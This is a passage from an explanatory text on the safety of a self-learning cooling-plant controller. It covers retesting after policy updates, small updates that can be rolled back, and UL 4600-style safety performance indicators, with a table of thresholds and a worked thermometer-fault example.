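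Every policy update can change what counts as normal, so the tests have to be repeated. Luo and colleagues retrained daily, and the latest version of the hotel agent learns every night, which leaves no time for 59 live tests between updates. A practical compromise is to run replays and simulated faults automatically after every update, and live tests only after larger changes.

Keeping updates small also helps. Ali and colleagues penalise a new policy for departing from the one it replaces, score it on recorded days it did not train on, and can restore the previous version by copying a file. One of their targets is to keep the typical valve command within 5 percentage points of the original policy's. Comparing each policy only with the previous night's would let small changes add up. After an update, the owner should also start a separate violation count, since a correction may not stop the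 violations, as Waymo found with school buses.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600 is an American safety standard for autonomous products, mainly self-driving vehicles. It requires a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument rests on many claims about the product, its surroundings and the people who operate it. A *safety performance indicator* is a measurement with a threshold that tests whether one of those claims is still true.

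The standard was not written for cooling plants, but an owner could borrow the idea.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor finds thermometer errors above 0.5 degrees within an hour | Errors first found by the weekly hand-held check | None |
| The old controller can recover from any margin above 0.5 degrees | Violations after a handover above that margin | None |
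| Operators respond to alarms within 15 minutes | Share of responses that take longer | 5% |
| The water rarely exceeds its limit | Violations per 10,000 steps | 1 |

Performance measures, such as energy saved or average water temperature, describe how well the plant does its job, and a good day can make up for a bad one. Good days can't make up for a safety indicator passing its threshold. When that happens, a claim in the safety case is false or its evidence is out of date, and the owner has to correct the plant or the argument even if nobody has been harmed.

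Suppose the weekly check finds that the thermometer reads 0.6 degrees too low and no alarm has sounded. The weather has been cool, so the water has stayed below its limit, and the plant has saved more energy than usual. Every performance measure is good, but the indicator shows that the monitor failed, so the owner can repair it before the next heatwave.

The violation count in the last row is also a safety indicator, but like the count of violations after a handover, it rises only after the water has exceeded its limit. The thermometer check and the response times can reveal a weakness earlier. If the water overheats while the first three indicators are within their thresholds, the safety case has probably missed a cause, and the owner needs to add a claim about that cause and an indicator to test the claim.
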